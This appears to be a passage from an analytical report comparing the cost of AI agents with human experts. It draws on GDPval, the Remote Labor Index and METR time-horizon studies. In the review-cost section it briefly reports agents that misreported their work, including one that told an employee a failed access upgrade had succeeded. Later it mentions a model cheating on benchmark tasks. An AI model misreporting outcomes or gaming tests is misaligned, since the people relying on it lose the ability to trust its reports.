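All these calculations assume that the reviewer catches every bad draft. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, but they did measure how bad GPT-5's failures were by asking other experts to rate deliverables that had lost to the human expert's. About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic," meaning that the work would have been harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 26 percent, the expert judged the work unfit for use. In 23 percent, the expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's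 version.

Since GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, about one deliverable in 55 was catastrophic. A company that skipped review would save $360 a task, but it would lose all of that if catastrophic errors cost more than about $20,000 each on average, even if the merely unusable drafts did no damage. With a reviewer who misses one catastrophic error in ten, the saving is $54 a task and one such error gets through in about 550 tasks, so the break-even cost is around $30,000 per error. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI, because human experts also make catastrophic errors and the study didn't count them.

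Lijo generalizes this calculation into a break-even defect cost, the time a tool saves per task divided by the extra errors it lets through per task. Lijo applies it to a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. The tool was worth using only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes, which is longer than the task took without AI.

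Reviewers can't rely on an agent's closing message to show that a run failed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs from 12 models. In 81 percent of them, the agent had changed some records and finished with an ordinary closing message, as if it had done the job. In one case, an agent tried to upgrade an employee's access, received an error and told the employee that the upgrade had gone through.

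### Can checking get cheaper?

Patwardhan and colleagues think their formula overstates the cost of using the model, because reviewers get faster as they become familiar with a task, and a professional who sees what went wrong can write a better prompt for the next attempt. If the review cost halved, GPT-5's one-try ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.73 and the lower limit from 0.24 to 0.12.

They also point out that somebody usually reviews human work too. This is a fair objection, but it changes the ratio less than one might expect. If every human deliverable also needs an $86 review, including the ones people produce after a rejected AI draft, the human cost rises to $447 and GPT-5's ratio becomes 0.80.

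Some researchers leave out checking because both AI and human work need it. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) reports a 94 percent time saving on coding 150 interview transcripts, because generating the codes with AI takes a user 25 minutes, compared with 450 minutes for an expert. But leaving out the same checking time from both sides overstates the percentage saved. If checking took one minute per transcript either way, the totals would be 175 and 600 minutes, and the saving would be 71 percent.

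A stronger reply is that people keep the useful parts of a rejected draft instead of starting again. Lijo puts GPT-5's time ratio at 0.28 if a failed draft takes no time to fix and 0.89 if it needs a full redo (speedups of 3.56 and 1.12). The severity ratings suggest where an undemanding employer would fall in that range. About 18 percent of GPT-5's deliverables were rated unfit for use or worse, and redoing only those would bring the cost to $151 and the ratio to 0.42. But the employer would then be accepting some work that is worse than the expert's, so the comparison would no longer be between equal deliverables.

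Few studies measure checking directly, and they don't show that better drafts eliminate it. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They rated the drafts about as good as their own work and changed an estimated 8.3 percent of the content, but they reported no significant time saving. They were responsible for the reports and still had to verify everything. The study is small and relies on the physicians' impressions instead of timing their work.

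Lijo offers a theory of why checking time falls slowly as models improve. Suppose that finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. A sensible reviewer would then check for about 12 minutes if one draft in ten has an error, and for less than a minute if one in a hundred does. Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so in this example every tenfold cut in the error rate saves 11.5 minutes. Cutting it from 61 to 15 percent, roughly the change in rejected drafts from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, would save only seven. Once the error rate falls below about 0.85 percent, checking takes more time than it saves on average.

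Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, base a theory of the whole economy on this bottleneck. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verifying it is:

checker's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience

Some programming errors show up within milliseconds, but it may take years to find out whether an investment decision was right. An experienced checker can judge the outcome sooner but charges more. If a senior checker costs twice as much per hour as a junior one and works only one and a half times as fast, verification costs a third more. Catalini and colleagues call this possibility "verification cost disease."

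They conclude that AI work adds real value only where it is cheaper than human work and checking it costs less than the task is worth. Where checking costs more than the task is worth, companies have an incentive to use the output unchecked. This matters when using the cost ratio to measure substitution, because these companies would respond to the raw ratio and might replace people well before the cost per accepted result justified it.

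Catalini and colleagues don't estimate how large these costs are, and part of their conclusion follows from how they define verification. Once a check becomes automatic, such as running a test on a program, they count it as execution, so the verification that remains is human work almost by definition. How quickly checks can become automatic is an open question.

Using AI to check AI work is the obvious way to speed up checking, although automated judges can overrate that work. Catalini and colleagues expect it to create false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Lijo tested it on one-page briefs containing nine figures from company filings, with one Anthropic model reviewing another's drafts. In one experiment, Lijo planted errors in 30 percent of the briefs. When told the true rate, the reviewer caught every error. When told the rate was 3 percent, it looked up far fewer figures,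 and errors remained in 22.5 percent of the briefs. In another experiment, Lijo planted no errors and the reviewer had nothing to correct, so a cheap model's drafts plus AI review cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model do the work alone.

These briefs were easy to check because the correct answers were on file. Even so, an employer needs evidence before it stops reviewing them. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate is below the 0.85 percent threshold in Lijo's example, a company would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. At GDPval's $86 a review, that would cost about $30,000. A company that orders thousands of similar reports a year could easily afford this, but for most one-off work the review cost would remain.

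## Completed freelance projects: the Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that freelancers had already done, most of them for paying clients, so its human cost is usually the fee a client paid, whereas GDPval estimates the human cost. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025.

To build the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork, paid them an average of $41 per project for samples of past work, and added some projects from elsewhere online. After removing projects that were incomplete or unsuitable for a test, they had 240.

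Each project consists of a client's brief, the input files and the finished work. In one, a jewelry designer made a 3D model of a client's engagement ring with a different cut of stone, along with realistic images of the ring in rose and yellow gold. In another, an animator made a one-minute advertisement for a tree-care company to fit a recorded voiceover.

The average fee was $633 and the average project took 28.9 hours. A few large jobs raise these averages; the median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The fees total $143,991, including $22,500 for the most expensive project.

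Dividing the average fee by the average time gives about $22 an hour, compared with $54 for GDPval's experts. If an agent's computing cost per hour of human work were the same on both benchmarks, the ratio of its cost to the human cost would be about two and a half times as high on the Remote Labor Index.

### The reasonable client

Up to three raters compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of AI deliverables that a majority of raters accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so raters judge the work as a whole. If the freelancer's version has a small flaw, raters have to forgive a similar flaw in the AI's.

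The raters agreed 94.4 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GDPval's experts. High agreement was to be expected, because nearly all the AI work failed. Two raters who each approved a random 3 percent of projects would agree about 94 percent of the time.

The audits are better evidence. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that the raters had accepted. Two of them also re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongful rejections. But with a sample that small, up to 5.8 percent of the rejections could still be mistakes, more than twice the best agent's score at launch.

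### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent

The best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or 6 of 240. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each, GPT-5 four, the ChatGPT agent three and Gemini 2.5 Pro two. About 46 percent of the deliverables were of poor quality, 36 percent were incomplete and 18 percent had corrupted or unusable files. Some agents submitted an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The agents did better at sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

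Freelancers had charged $1,720 for the work that Manus completed, or 1.2 percent of the total for all projects. That is less than half the percentage of projects it completed, but it doesn't prove that Manus succeeded only at small jobs. A few very expensive projects make up much of the total, so an agent that completed six random projects would usually have a smaller share of the money than of the projects.

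In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. The previous record was 4.2 percent, set by Claude Opus 4.6.

Early coverage gave a slightly higher figure for Fable 5. Clark (2026) put it at 16.1 percent in *Import AI 464*, a newsletter from July 6. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the evaluation had covered only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and difficulty levels.

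Thirty-five successes out of 218 is 16.1 percent. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 35 out of 240, or 14.6 percent. The revised score of 15.8 percent matches 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 apparently completed three of the missing projects.

If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar jobs, 38 successes would put Fable 5's true success rate between about 12 and 21 percent, and six would put Manus's between 1 and 5 percent. The improvement is clearly larger than chance would produce, but better models may not account for all of it.

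The early scaffolds made the models look less capable than they were. GPT-5 completed 1.7 percent of projects by typing commands and 0.8 percent with a scaffold for operating a screen and mouse, which ended sessions after an hour by default. In July the Center used two everyday programming tools, Claude Code and Codex CLI, and also let the agents operate graphical programs. It gave them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a powerful graphics processor when a job needed one.

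A second agent also reviewed each draft as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the reviewer approved it or the budget ran out. The Center found that this loop improved results. But it doesn't appear to have published scores for older models in the new setup, so it is unknown how much of the rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent came from the models themselves.

Fable 5's score also tops the public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Neither organization appears to have published results for models released since July, such as GPT-6 Astra, and the best agents can probably do more now. Epoch AI's benchmark catalog entry, *Remote Labor Index*, still puts scores in the low single digits, but the July results are higher.

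### Autoflation

Mazeika and colleagues also propose a measure that combines success with price. Autoflation is the percentage fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when a buyer uses the cheapest method that works for each one:

autoflation = 1 − (total cost using the cheapest working method for each project) ÷ (total of the freelancers' fees)

The cheapest working method can be the freelancer or any agent in the test. If an agent's deliverable fails, the formula sets that agent's cost for the project to infinity, which rules it out. If every agent fails, the buyer pays the freelancer's fee.

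Suppose a company needs a logo, an explainer video and a data dashboard, and two agents try all three.

| Project | Freelancer | Agent A | Agent B | Cheapest working method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logo | $200 | $4, accepted | $3, rejected | $4 |
| Explainer video | $1,000 | $10, rejected | $12, rejected | $1,000 |
| Data dashboard | $300 | $6, rejected | $5, accepted | $5 |
| Total | $1,500 | $20 | $20 | $1,009 |

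The set costs $1,009 instead of $1,500, so autoflation is 33 percent.

This figure leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Including the $31 spent on the four rejected deliverables reduces the saving to 31 percent. The formula also assumes that the buyer knows in advance which agent will succeed at which project, and this matters much more. Otherwise, somebody has to check the work. If each check costs $20, running both agents on every project and checking all six results brings the total to $1,160 and the saving to 23 percent. Using only agent A, checking its work and hiring freelancers for the two projects it fails would save 8 percent.

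Testing another agent can never lower autoflation, because a failure leaves the cheapest method unchanged and a success can only reduce the cost. Part of any rise would therefore come from testing more agents. A single project can also raise autoflation sharply. The first agent to complete the $22,500 job cheaply would add almost 16 points.

Scale Labs uses a related measure called cost savings, the average percentage saved per project, with failures counted as zero. Agent A would score 33 percent, because it saved 98 percent on one project out of three. But the company's bill would fall by only 13 percent, even if failed attempts and checking cost nothing, because that project, the logo, was the cheapest of the three.

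Neurohive's *Remote Labor Index*, a summary of the original paper, puts autoflation at launch at 4 percent. That is close to the maximum possible, because the agents' earnings add up to $6,626, or 4.6 percent of the total, even when a project completed by two agents is counted twice.

A buyer would have lost money pursuing that saving. Each AI deliverable cost $2.34 to generate on average, and a rater took 11.4 minutes to judge it, worth about $4 at the freelancers' rate of $22 an hour. The launch test covered seven setups, including two for GPT-5. Running all seven on every project and checking each result once would have cost about $11,000 and saved at most $6,626. If Manus cost the same as the average agent, a buyer using it alone would have spent $1,560 to save $1,720, a gain of about 0.1 percent on the whole set.

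### What an accepted project costs

The Center doesn't appear to have published average spending or an updated autoflation figure for the July models. It did publish a spending cap per project, which was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 and $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Dividing the cap by the automation rate gives an upper bound on the computing cost per accepted project. The table also divides that bound by the average fee of $633.

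| Model | Automation rate | Budget cap | Computing cost per accepted project, at most | Cost ratio, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $800 | 1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $600 | 0.95 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $950 | 1.50 |

For Fable 5, the bound is well above the human fee, but average spending can be far below the cap. At launch, the cap was $30 and average spending was $2.34. Manus's computing cost per accepted project would be $1,200 based on the cap but $94 based on the average.

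Fable 5 probably used more of its budget than the launch agents did, because its review loop can keep running until it reaches the cap. The Center says Fable 5 needed a higher cap to finish most projects, which suggests that many cost more than $50. If half did, average spending was at least $25 and the computing cost per accepted project was at least $158. The cost ratio would then be between 0.25 and 1.5, compared with 0.15 for Manus.

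The cost ratio may have risen while the automation rate increased sixfold. The computing cost per accepted project has fallen since launch only if Fable 5's attempts cost less than about $15 each on average.

Including the cost of review makes the comparison more favorable to Fable 5. At launch, a buyer had to check 40 deliverables to find an acceptable one, which cost about $166 at the raters' speed. With Fable 5, a buyer has to check about six, which costs $26. The full cost per accepted project would have fallen if Fable 5's average spending was below $37.

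A client would probably take longer to review the work than the raters did, because the raters had the freelancer's finished version to compare with the AI's and could stop as soon as they found a serious flaw. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to slow down as AI work improves and its errors become harder to spot.

A buyer who has Fable 5 try a job once before hiring a freelancer can spend up to 15.8 percent of the freelancer's fee on the attempt and on checking the result, and still break even. That is $100 for a job with the average fee and $32 for a job with the median fee of $200.

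### Longer jobs weren't harder

On GDPval, the models did worse on longer tasks, and METR's time horizons depend on the same pattern in software. But in the index, the Center found that the models' success rates were flat or slightly higher on projects that had taken the freelancer longer. It concluded that a time horizon doesn't fit this kind of work and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

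The Center explains that because the work is so varied, the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how difficult it is for the models. Transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game can be quick for a professional but beyond the models' abilities, while the models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

In the half-life model, an agent eventually costs more than a person as tasks get longer. If the success rate instead stays constant regardless of length, so does the expected number of attempts, while the human fee rises with the hours. A buyer should then try the agent on the most expensive projects first. With a 15.8 percent chance of success, and not counting the cost of review, Fable 5 would be worth trying on any job above about $950, even if it spent its whole $150 budget.

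But the evidence that success rates stay flat as projects get longer is weak. Fable 5 completed only 38 projects and GPT-5.5 only 15, and freelancers reported hours for 84 percent of the full set, so each group has few successes and a moderate trend could go unnoticed. Length may also matter within one type of work. A ten-minute animation could be harder for an agent than a one-minute animation, even if animations as a group are no harder than floor plans.

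### An automated judge that overrated new models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center tried replacing the raters with an AI agent that opened both deliverables in professional software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. It set the agent's threshold to accept about 3.3 percent of work by four earlier models, as the human raters had, and then used the same threshold on two newer models.

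| Model | Human raters | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so the Center considers it useful for comparing them but not for measuring how much work they can do.

One client, for example, wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, along with a crude, misshapen 3D model. To catch this, a reviewer has to open the model and inspect its geometry, and current agents are still bad at using the software for that. The reviewing agent in the July setup probably misses some of the same faults.

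An error this large would make the cost ratio misleading. Using the judge's acceptance rate instead of the human raters' lowers the upper bound on GPT-5.5's computing cost per accepted project from $800 to $279, and the ratio from 1.26 to 0.44. Because the judge was accurate for the older models but accepted too many projects from the newer ones, using its results would also exaggerate how fast the ratio is falling. Anyone using the ratio as an early warning of takeoff would see a sharp drop that the human raters' results don't support.

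### Fees and missing work

The fees are closer to market prices than GDPval's wages are, but the freelancers reported them from their own records or memory. Some gave a fair price for redoing the work instead of the amount a client had paid, and when a freelancer gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues used the midpoint. Most of the projects with a known date are from the past five years, and the fees aren't adjusted for inflation, so today's prices would probably be higher and the cost ratio lower.

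However, the recruited freelancers had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours of work, or about $10 an hour, less than half the $22 an hour implied by the projects. The freelancers may have offered samples of their best-paid work, or underestimated how long it took. If fees were typically nearer $10 an hour, the cost ratio would be about twice as high.

The selection of projects also affects the automation rate. According to Neurohive, video makes up 13 percent of the set, 3D modeling 12, graphic design 11, game development 10, architecture 7 and product design 6. More than half of the index is therefore visual work, and agents often misjudge the images, movement and spatial layouts they have to check.

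Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, so including them would have shown little about its limits. They also left out mobile and desktop apps, which their evaluation platform couldn't display. Including all these jobs would probably raise the automation rate. The current rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much of Upwork's work AI could take over, and trends in demand and pay on Upwork may look quite different from the index's results.

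Other omissions make the agents look better. The index excludes tutoring, project management, customer service and anything else that requires working with clients or a team. It also excludes search engine optimization and similar work whose results take time to appear. An agent could score 100 percent and still do badly at these jobs.

Even in the remaining projects, a freelancer's fee may have covered conversations and revisions that the AI's bill doesn't include. The launch prompt told agents to read the brief and ask no questions. This saves the client's time, but the agent can't find out what the client wants or fix small problems the client points out. If one round of comments would make many of the rejected deliverables acceptable, the cost per accepted project would be lower than these figures suggest, even after paying for the client's time.

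## Cost per hour of human-equivalent work on software tasks

The time a person needed for a freelance project in the Remote Labor Index did little to predict whether an agent would succeed at it. But in software, agents fail more often as tasks get longer, so researchers can calculate another kind of cost ratio, the agent's bill divided by the hours of human work it replaces, and compare it with an engineer's hourly pay.

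METR hired people to do a set of software tasks and timed them. It also ran AI agents on the same tasks and logged the tokens they used. Two analyses of the results disagree about whether agents are getting cheaper relative to engineers. In December 2025, Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost of agents was rising exponentially. In March 2026, Anders Cairns Woodruff replied on the forum LessWrong, in *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable*, that agents cost about 3 percent as much as people and that this share wasn't rising.

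### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and describes the current procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people it hires have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful human times, an average that one very slow person affects less than an ordinary mean. Each agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve of this form to the results:

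chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the agent succeeds at 67 percent of one-hour tasks, 33 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of eight-hour tasks. An agent can therefore complete some tasks much longer than its time horizon, which matters for the cost dispute.

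Time horizons have grown quickly. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January interview with a METR researcher, puts Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

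These figures have become less certain as they have grown. The enlarged test that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modeling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a bigger problem by cheating on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. An hourly cost calculated from these horizons would vary 24-fold for the same computing bill.

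The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score most of the results. The horizon measures how much human labor an AI can replace at a 50 percent success rate, not how long an AI can work alone, as METR (2026) warned in January. METR compares the humans whose labor it measures to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. The AI agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

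### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

Ord wanted to know an agent's hourly cost, which is its cost for a task at its 50 percent horizon divided by the hours a human would need for that task. If agents handle tasks three times as long each year and the cost per task also triples, they stay equally competitive with people. If cost grows faster than task length, part of the progress in METR's chart comes from extravagant spending. Ord compared that situation to Formula 1, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

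Ord couldn't simply use METR's total spending, because it can be many times what a result required. To find a model's best performance, METR lets the agent keep using tokens until more of them stop helping, and sometimes well beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, which plots the horizon each model reaches against the budget per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines for lower hourly costs lie further to the left.

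For each model, Ord drew the cheapest such line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Below that budget, a 10 percent increase in spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10 percent. Above it, returns diminish, and eventually the curve flattens. Ord placed the saturation point where the slope falls to a tenth, so a 10 percent increase in spending adds only 1 percent to the horizon, and doubling the budget adds about 7 percent. He acknowledged that a tenth was a somewhat arbitrary choice.

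People cost at least $120 an hour on the chart. The table divides Ord's hourly figures for agents by that amount.

| Agent and point on its curve | Cost per human-equivalent hour | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sweet spot | $0.40 | 0.003 |
| Grok 4, start of its plateau | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | 1.0 |
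| o3, sweet spot | $40 | 0.33 |
| o3, tasks of 1.5 hours | $350 | 2.9 |

GPT-5's budget is about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, or about 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long. The additional 75 minutes of human-equivalent work cost around $184 an hour, which is more than an engineer costs.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord called the correlation at the sweet spots weak but clear. He concluded that the cost of reaching METR's horizons was growing exponentially, that even the hourly cost was rising, and that some models now cost nearly as much per hour as a person. On this view, practical uses of agents would lag increasingly far behind METR's trend.

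Ord was suspicious of the OpenAI figures, though, because METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord thought the true costs might be several times lower. OpenAI's list price for output was $60 per million tokens for o1 and $10 for GPT-5. If METR's estimate was six times too high, GPT-5's cost on two-hour tasks would drop from $120 an hour to $20, and the ratio from 1.0 to 0.17. The upward trend would also weaken, because o3 and GPT-5 supply much of it. A second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, still showed higher token use with longer horizons, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller.

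### The case that agents aren't getting dearer

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* gives two reasons why an AI's cost per task might rise. The AI might be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a person did them, or it might be using more compute for the same amount of human work. Suppose an agent moves from tasks that take a $120-an-hour engineer one hour to tasks that take eight. If its cost per task rises from $4 to $32, the ratio of its cost to the engineer's stays at 0.03. If its cost rises to $320, the ratio is 0.33, and further gains that rely on more compute for the same work would soon make the agent more expensive than the engineer.

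Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the affordable kind, but illustrated the argument with invented data. Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length, so he and Redwood agree about what to measure but disagree about the numbers.

Woodruff used METR's records of individual runs to compare AI and human costs on the same tasks. For each model, the comparison includes the tasks it completed whose human time was within roughly a quarter of the model's 50 percent horizon. The AI cost of each run is its token count multiplied by the average of the model's input and output prices, and the human cost comes from METR's data. The median ratio of AI cost to human cost for current frontier models was about 0.03, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

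Among the tasks that agents completed, longer ones didn't have higher cost ratios either. Woodruff points out that this is probably a selection effect, because agents complete few long tasks and those are likely to be the cheap ones. But only completed tasks can lengthen the time horizon, so the finding is still evidence against the idea that expensive long tasks are driving the trend.

In a third test, Woodruff asked how fast progress would be if companies refused to spend more than a set share of the human cost. The affordable time horizon is the longest task for which this product is at least one half:

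chance that the agent succeeds × chance that a success costs less than the cap

Woodruff tested caps on AI spending of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of the human cost. The affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months with each cap and with no cap. The tightest cap allows at most $3.75 for a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer an hour. It excluded some models, but enough recent ones stayed under it that the doubling time stayed about the same. Requiring an 80 percent chance of success gave similar doubling times, though from fewer models.

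### A budget divided by the wrong hours

Woodruff's main objection is to the numerator in Ord's fraction. METR's chart shows the maximum an agent may spend on any one task, and agents spend much less on most tasks. The horizon also depends on a curve fitted to all the tasks, including those much longer than the horizon. When a higher budget lets an agent finish some four-hour tasks, the whole curve shifts and the 50 percent point moves up.

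In a hypothetical example, an agent with a budget of $2 per task has a horizon of one hour. With a $16 budget, it finishes several four-hour tasks, and its fitted horizon rises to 1.6 hours. Ord's method gives $16 ÷ 1.6, or $10 an hour. But if the agent's successful attempts at 1.6-hour tasks still use only $1.60 each, the real computing cost of that work is $1 an hour.

GPT-5's data fit this pattern. Woodruff found that GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method needs a budget of $10 or more to reach a horizon in that range. Above $10, GPT-5's horizon grew mostly because it finished tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Across models, Ord's method gave hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median cost of successful tasks near the horizon. An error that varies this much between models would distort the trend in hourly costs as well as their level.

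This objection is correct about the computing bill. At launch, the Remote Labor Index's agents also used only a small part of their budgets. But a buyer must be willing to lose the whole budget on a failed attempt, and Woodruff's main figure leaves out failed attempts.

Including them requires another calculation. If an agent succeeds with probability p, a success costs s and a failure costs f, the average computing cost of one success is:

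s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

At the 50 percent horizon, the cost per success is s + f, where s is the cost of a successful attempt and f is the cost of a failed one. For GPT-5 on a 90-minute task, s is about $1.29. If every failure used a full $10 budget, each success would cost $11.29, compared with $180 for an engineer at Ord's rate. The ratio of AI cost to human cost would rise from 0.007 to 0.06, still far below 1. When Woodruff included failures, the ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which used a lot of computing on failed attempts, but they changed little for most other models, and the upward trend didn't reappear.

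The calculation assumes that telling success from failure costs nothing. METR scores attempts automatically, but an employer usually has no program that can do this. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' code changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. If the same applied to METR's tasks, an agent at its 50 percent horizon would produce acceptable work a quarter of the time, and a computing ratio of 0.03 per attempt would become 0.12 per accepted result. Adding GDPval's review cost, 24 percent of the human cost for each attempt, raises the ratio to 1.08.

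Woodruff's conclusion that cost adds no bottleneck beyond capability holds for the cost of computing but not for the cost of checking the work. Woodruff suggests that companies could retry "identified failures" and still profit, but identifying them accounts for most of the cost.

### Errors in prices and human hours

METR's records mostly give one token total per run, without separating input from output, so Woodruff averaged the two prices, which assumes that a run uses equal amounts of each. Agents constantly reread their files and earlier steps, so most of their tokens are probably input, which is cheaper. At prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the simple average is $9, but if nine tokens in ten were input, the true average would be $4.20. Woodruff compared the estimates with a few runs for which METR had recorded the exact cost and found them reasonable.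 Any remaining error probably overstates the agents' cost.

The human cost estimates have errors in both directions. METR says its human completion times are probably too long for professionals who already know the project. If an employee familiar with the code needed a third of the time, Woodruff's AI-to-human cost ratio of 0.03 would become 0.09. But METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out the cost of failed human work, just as Woodruff's main result leaves out the cost of failed AI work. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). If the human cost rose by as much, a ratio of 0.03 would fall to between 0.020 and 0.023.

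ErnestScribbler also found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results support estimates of the cost ratio's direction better than estimates of its level.

The pace of the early trend is harder to interpret because difficulty for AI does not rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian found that it hardly rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, and then rises steadily. A model that could do 3-minute tasks therefore needed little improvement to do 30-minute ones, and if it used about the same computing on both, its cost per human-equivalent hour would have fallen almost tenfold for that reason alone. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase in length, but it requires much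 more improvement. Hourly costs can therefore fall and then rise across the whole range even if the models have not changed in efficiency.

Costs may differ on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from METR's trend with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If an agent used as much computing on one hour of messy work as on 33 hours of tidy work, an AI-to-human cost ratio of 0.03 would rise to about 1. This is an extreme case, since agents probably use less computing on shorter tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models tried tasks from Epoch AI's own work and that none met its standard for an employee.

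A headline hourly price can also refer to either an hour of human-equivalent work or an hour of the agent's running time. In September 2026, the newsletter Latent.Space presented GPT-6 Astra as an AI engineer available for less than $6 an hour, a twentieth of Ord's rate for a person. That comparison is right if $6 buys the work a person does in an hour. If it buys an hour of running time, the agent is even cheaper relative to a person, because METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete. At five times the speed, $6 of running time would replace $600 of human work.

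Woodruff's figures are the better guide to the computing cost of software work that agents can already do. They cover more and newer models than Ord's and measure what runs used rather than what they were allowed to use. Ord commented on a draft of the reply but doesn't appear to have published a response. He had earlier told a reader that his data were enough to raise the question and suggest what an answer might look like, but not to settle it. Neither analysis includes the models released since the spring, whose week-long tasks would be a harder test.

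### Old abilities get cheaper while the best result may not

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the price of a fixed level of ability with the price of the best result available. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen very fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the price per token of reaching a given benchmark score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, with a median of 50. Newer models often use more tokens per answer, so the price of a finished answer has probably fallen less.

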